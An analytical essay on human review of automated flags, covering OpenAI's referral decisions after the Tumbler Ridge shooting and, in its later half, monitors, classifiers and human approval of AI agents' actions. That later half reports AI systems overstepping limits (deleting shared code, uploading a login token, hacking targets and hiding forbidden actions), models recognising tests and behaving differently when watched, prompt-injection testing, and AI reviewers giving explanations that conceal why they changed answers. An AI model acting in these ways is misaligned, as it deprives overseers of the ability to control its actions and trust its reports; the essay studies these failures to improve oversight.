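Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who runs the public relations team, took part in the original decision. The statement Bond quotes doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

How to improve a review stage depends on who disagreed. If a dozen people read the same conversations and disagreed with each other, the company needed clearer criteria. If its trained investigators agreed but managers overruled them, more training for reviewers would not help, and the company should reconsider who makes the final decision.

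Outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat records (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Even with the records, readers who know about the shooting would see the warning signs more easily than the reviewers did. A fairer test would compare this account with others that looked equally alarming in June 2025 and count how many of those users later hurt anyone.

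### Whether a call would have helped

British Columbia's filing, which Weichel quotes, claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The RCMP, Canada's national police force, already knew the user. Officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, so another report might have made little difference.

But her history with the police is also the best argument for calling them. OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and the police knew about the guns, but neither had both. Suppose the conversations alone implied a 1 percent risk of an attack and, among people who write such things, a history like hers is ten times as common in those who go on to attack as in those who don't. The odds of an attack would rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a risk of about 9 percent. If reviewers must find imminent danger in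 the chat itself before calling, the decision leaves out what the police could add.

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for users who never mention a target, a means or a time, and that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She knew by then what the user had done, so her statement doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable under the old criteria.

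O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so OpenAI may have changed them before the shooting. If it did, checking recently banned accounts against the new criteria might have led someone to look at this one again. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Any service that lowers a threshold should also reassess past cases, starting with the most serious ones that fell just short of the old threshold.

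### What 200 referrals can't show

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week, which works out to roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users. OpenAI didn't give the figures needed to judge whether this is too few or too many.

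| Missing figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Flags that people reviewed | Whether reviewers chose the 200 from a thousand cases or a million |
| Flags that reviewers dismissed, and recommendations that managers overruled | Whose judgement decides the outcome |
| Referrals in which the police found a real threat | The PPV, and how many people the police approached without cause |
| Later violence by users whom OpenAI reviewed but didn't refer | How many dangerous users reviewers missed |
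| Referrals in earlier quarters | Whether the new criteria changed anything |

Rijo (2026) adds in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't name the countries involved or state how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page is more exact about suspected child exploitation, listing 126,597 reports to a US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026.

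OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories as evidence. One is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

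This referral may have saved a child's life or caused a serious injustice, and an arrest doesn't show which. The absence of an attack doesn't either, because the referral could have prevented one or the person could have been harmless. What the police find when they arrive is better evidence, so an independent panel could review a sample of referrals and check for weapons, a written plan or earlier threats to the same person. As the lawyer's objection suggests, officers should also get both sides of the conversation, because a threat may read differently if ChatGPT had been helping the user write a story.

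OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report early in 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing any of the figures in the table.

### Missing an attacker or reporting someone harmless

An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. In one quarter, 100 users of a chatbot are planning serious violence. Software flags 90 of them, along with 10,000 harmless users. Strict reviewers refer 80 percent of the dangerous users they see and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Lenient reviewers need less evidence, and refer 90 percent of the dangerous users and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

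| | Strict reviewers | Lenient reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 72 | 81 |
| Dangerous users missed, including 10 with no flag | 28 | 19 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 500 |
| PPV of a referral | 42% | 14% |

The lenient reviewers catch nine more dangerous users and report 400 more harmless ones, or about 44 harmless users for each extra dangerous one. If each catch prevented a mass shooting, most people would probably accept that. If the police stopped only one in ten of the attacks they heard about, there would be about 440 needless reports for each attack prevented. Officers who keep visiting harmless people may also start to treat these reports as routine, as clinicians can with alerts.

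Reporting people without cause can seriously harm them. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the distress that needless police involvement causes individuals and families. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that low reporting standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He adds that a duty to report chatbot conversations would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. He thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and how many reports they make each year.

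People who want a duty to warn reply that OpenAI already reads flagged conversations, so most of the privacy loss has happened by the time a reviewer sees a threat. British Columbia's main legal argument draws on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that established that psychotherapists may have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have only the text. However, OpenAI has publicly promised to detect and refer threats, and the province also alleges that it did this carelessly.

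By late September, OpenAI had not answered these claims on their merits. It had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

If a court held companies liable only for dangers their reviewers had noticed, companies could reduce their liability by reviewing less. Liability for dangers they should have noticed would give them a reason to scan more conversations and report more users, which is what Geist fears.

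Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting companies decide whether to notify the police. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money" from them. The B.C. government (2026) wants clear reporting thresholds that apply to every AI company in Canada. The legal clinic CIPPIC describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. That would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it, but more strangers would see private conversations.

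Geist and the province disagree about how low the threshold should be, but his demand for published standards and numbers is compatible with either position. Without those numbers, neither side can show how many harmless people a lower threshold would affect.

### Pressure to refer more users

Tumbler Ridge has probably made reviewers more willing to call the police. OpenAI gave no totals for earlier quarters to compare with the 200, so this is an inference. Reviewers now know that a decision to dismiss a flag could end up in a lawsuit, while a needless referral will rarely make the news. Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied released fewer defendants after a highly publicised crime, with no measurable fall in misconduct.

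A rise in referrals wouldn't prove that fear of blame caused it, because OpenAI also changed its criteria. The company could separate the two causes by taking flagged conversations from before the shooting, removing the dates and original decisions, and mixing them into reviewers' ordinary work. An outside panel with no stake in the result would apply the new written criteria to the same conversations. If the reviewers referred many users whom the panel would not, the reviewers would be going further than the criteria require.

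## Reviewing scores of what an AI system itself is doing

The companies that scan what people type to chatbots also scan what their own AI systems do. Many of these systems are agents, language models that can take actions such as running computer commands or editing files. Software called a monitor scores an agent's actions, or a model's internal activity, for signs of harm, and a person reviews some of what it flags.

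Some of the harm comes from mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a system for checking the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic logs its agents' mistakes, which include deleting shared code after misreading an instruction and uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Other cases look more like misconduct. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems that hacked real targets and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

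### A thousand flags for nine harmful actions

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

flags = 9 + (0.001 × 999,990) = about 1,009

PPV = 9 ÷ 1,009 = 0.9 percent

review time = 1,009 × 2 minutes = about 34 hours

This monitor is extremely good, with a positive likelihood ratio of 900, compared with about 10 for a published suicide-risk model. But harmful actions are so rare that fewer than one flag in 100 identifies one. At two minutes a flag, reading them all would take more than four people a full eight-hour day. Two minutes is optimistic, since a reviewer may need to know the agent's instructions and earlier actions. At ten minutes a flag, the work would take 168 hours.

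The company could raise the threshold or add a second automated check before a person sees anything. The figures in the last two rows are invented.

| Arrangement | Flags people review | Harmful actions among them | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor alone | 1,009 | 9 | 34 |
| A higher threshold, which catches 6 and wrongly flags 0.01% | 106 | 6 | 3.5 |
| A second check, which keeps 8 of the 9 and 5% of the false flags | 58 | 8 | 1.9 |

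The second check looks much better, but it needs to make different mistakes from the first. If both misclassify the same kinds of command, the second will let through most of the first's false flags.

Software could also pause every flagged action until someone reviews it. This is worthwhile if stopping one harmful action matters more than avoiding about 111 needless pauses, which seems likely when the action would wipe a database. But reviewers would then have a reason to hurry, because a thousand tasks would be waiting on them.

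None of these arrangements helps find the harmful action that the monitor missed. Reading 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions would take more than 300 hours and have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Because a company can learn very little about misses from random checks, it has to run the monitor on examples it already knows are harmful.

### What the monitors look at

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The second is a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, the third is an agent that investigates, and the fourth is a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic.

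A person at the end of such a chain sees cases that several pieces of software have already flagged as suspicious. That gives her good reason to take them seriously, but it may also make it hard for her to disagree. If each layer passes its conclusions to the next, agreement among four layers may be no stronger evidence than the result of one.

People review last because there is too much activity for them to check it all. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work and flagged problems within 30 minutes. It also caught every incident that people had reported. That is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many incidents both the staff and the monitor missed. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's own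 estimate of the extra compute its newer monitoring uses.

In January 2026, *AI Safety at the Frontier* noted that leading companies were using probes against misuse by customers, but that the systems it covered didn't address misconduct by the model itself. By October, OpenAI was using probes as the first layer of its monitoring for misconduct by its models.

Companies want to read a model's internal activity because its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it will do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

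Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words instead of giving a score, as a probe does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two models together. One turns a snapshot of internal activity into text, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text. A better reconstruction means the text must contain more information about the snapshot. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, though its output didn't mention this.

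The training rewards good reconstruction rather than true or readable descriptions, so a fluent sentence may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. A reviewer with a thousand flags can't do that for every flag, and a sentence about what a model was "thinking" may well persuade her more than a score of 0.7 would. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

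### People approving an agent's commands

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before most commands and file changes. Anthropic said users approved 93 percent of these requests, and warned in March 2026 that people stop paying close attention after so much clicking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that the figure was 97 percent by August. But users rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans.

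Nearly all of the commands are harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic reported a study that replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command during a session with each of 1,053 paid developers. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The refusal rate fell from 17 percent to 5 percent over long sessions, which is consistent with fatigue.

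Anthropic's classifier, a second model that reviews actions in the user's place, would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If people and the classifier missed commands independently, using both would catch

1 − (0.11 × 0.864) = 90.5 percent

so asking a person about every command would add only 1.5 points. Reviewers who did no better than these developers would stop about one of the nine harmful actions in the earlier example. Trained staff whose only job is to review flags should do better, though the study didn't test them. The developers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

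Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The company sells the product and benefits when customers' work isn't interrupted, so outside checks matter. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

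The classifier's false alarms are harder to judge. One customer, Gusto, found that about 10 percent of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. Like an override rate, though, the figure doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

Anthropic also cites a test of prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts against three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved the problem.

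For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. This makes sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer isn't worn out by other requests. People rejected 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

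### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for uses the Act lists, including some in policing, courts and hiring. One listed use is police software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which would include Spain's VioGén if it meets the Act's definition of AI. A coding agent at a software company would usually fall outside the list.

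The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias). For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain police and border work.

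Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, explaining it to students reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Having two people confirm separately is more promising because the second can't just defer to the first, though both may still defer to the software. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. If a provider offered a training session and a stop button, but its customers' reviewers caught one dangerous action in seven, regulators would have to decide whether that oversight was effective.

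They won't have to decide soon, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. The concern applies to all AI users. Professional reviewers may be more careful than the average user, but they also see far more output.

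### Letting AI models do the reviewing

AI models don't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier did far better than the developers. If people approve six in seven dangerous commands, a company might prefer to give the whole job to AI models. But AI reviewers often get another tool's findings along with the case, and two 2026 studies show that they can defer to those findings.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to find security flaws in pieces of code. Each piece came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The researchers also gave the models notes from a code analysis program, but made some of the notes false. These were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that a check was missing when it was there.

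False assurances lowered the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models searched for the check and found it. Seven other models from four companies showed the same asymmetry on average. True notes hardly helped.

Unlike the models, Allegheny County's screeners corrected scores that were too low more than scores that were too high. The two tasks are very different, but the models' pattern is more dangerous in safety work. An AI reviewer that checks flags but accepts safe ratings will remove false flags efficiently, and it will also tend to confirm an earlier layer's mistaken decision that a case is safe.

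Telling the models to treat the notes with suspicion didn't reliably help. The best instruction worked on the first set of code but failed on new examples. A better method was to check each note against the code in a separate step, then show the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances. A second model gained only half as much, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

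*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a small pilot in which four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images. The models then got a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool they could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table counts only the cases that a model answered correctly the first time.

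| Model | Switched to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Switched after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The study doesn't establish that newer models trust people too much or that they judge tools well. A model saw the tool's finding only if it called the tool, and Sonnet 5 did so in just 8 of its 15 cases. The tool's findings also came in a different format from people's. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong. In a human reviewer that would be neglect, since a reviewer who ignores a tool avoids its errors but also misses what it gets right.

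The models' explanations were no help in spotting the switches, because they almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding and usually cited the image as the reason for the new answer. For example, Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, then reported that the curve was missing "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". An auditor who read only the second explanation would think it was based on a fresh look at the image.

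A service that uses AI reviewers should therefore record each one's judgement before it sees any other system's verdict, and compare that with its final answer. The service should also test reviewers on both false alarms and false reassurances, because a reviewer that dismisses 95 percent of false flags may still miss a real problem that another layer has cleared.

### What carries over from human reviewers elsewhere

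Fatigue is the problem that most clearly applies to reviewing AI systems, since people approving an agent's commands became less careful over a session. The VA's remedy may also work here. Its staff kept responding to flags that were nearly all false when each flag had a named owner and managers tracked the work. A company could assign and track its monitor's flags the same way, rather than interrupt whichever engineer is using the agent.

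The rates at which radiologists and call screeners follow wrong scores are a poor guide to how often reviewers of an AI agent's work will do so. Radiologists and call screeners had handled similar cases before the software arrived, but a reviewer of an agent's work may have no such experience, and the work may be too long or technical for her to check. Like the people in the annotation experiment who caught typos but missed accounting errors, she might notice a command that deletes a folder but miss a subtle flaw in 2,000 lines of code. When she can't check the work, her agreement with the monitor is no further evidence that the score is right, and she needs a specialist or the authority to stop the task.

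A reviewer who approves a command that wipes a database will probably hear about it the same day, but if she approves code with a hidden weakness, years may pass before anyone notices. Experience could therefore make her better at catching failures that show up quickly, but no better at catching those that stay hidden.

The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI system may behave differently when it is being watched. The Decoder, a news site, describes a study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that tested training methods meant to reduce deceptive behaviour. The researchers found signs that models could tell they were in a test, which casts doubt on the results. A company that estimates the base rate of harmful actions from tests may therefore set it too low, which would make every PPV it calculates from that rate wrong. Recorded incidents can still be used to test reviewers,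 because the AI system's behaviour in them is already fixed.

A company can also often run a blocked command in an isolated copy of its systems to see what it would have destroyed. Testing a random sample of blocked commands this way would show how many of the blocks were needed. Courts and hospitals lack this advantage. A court, for example, can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.
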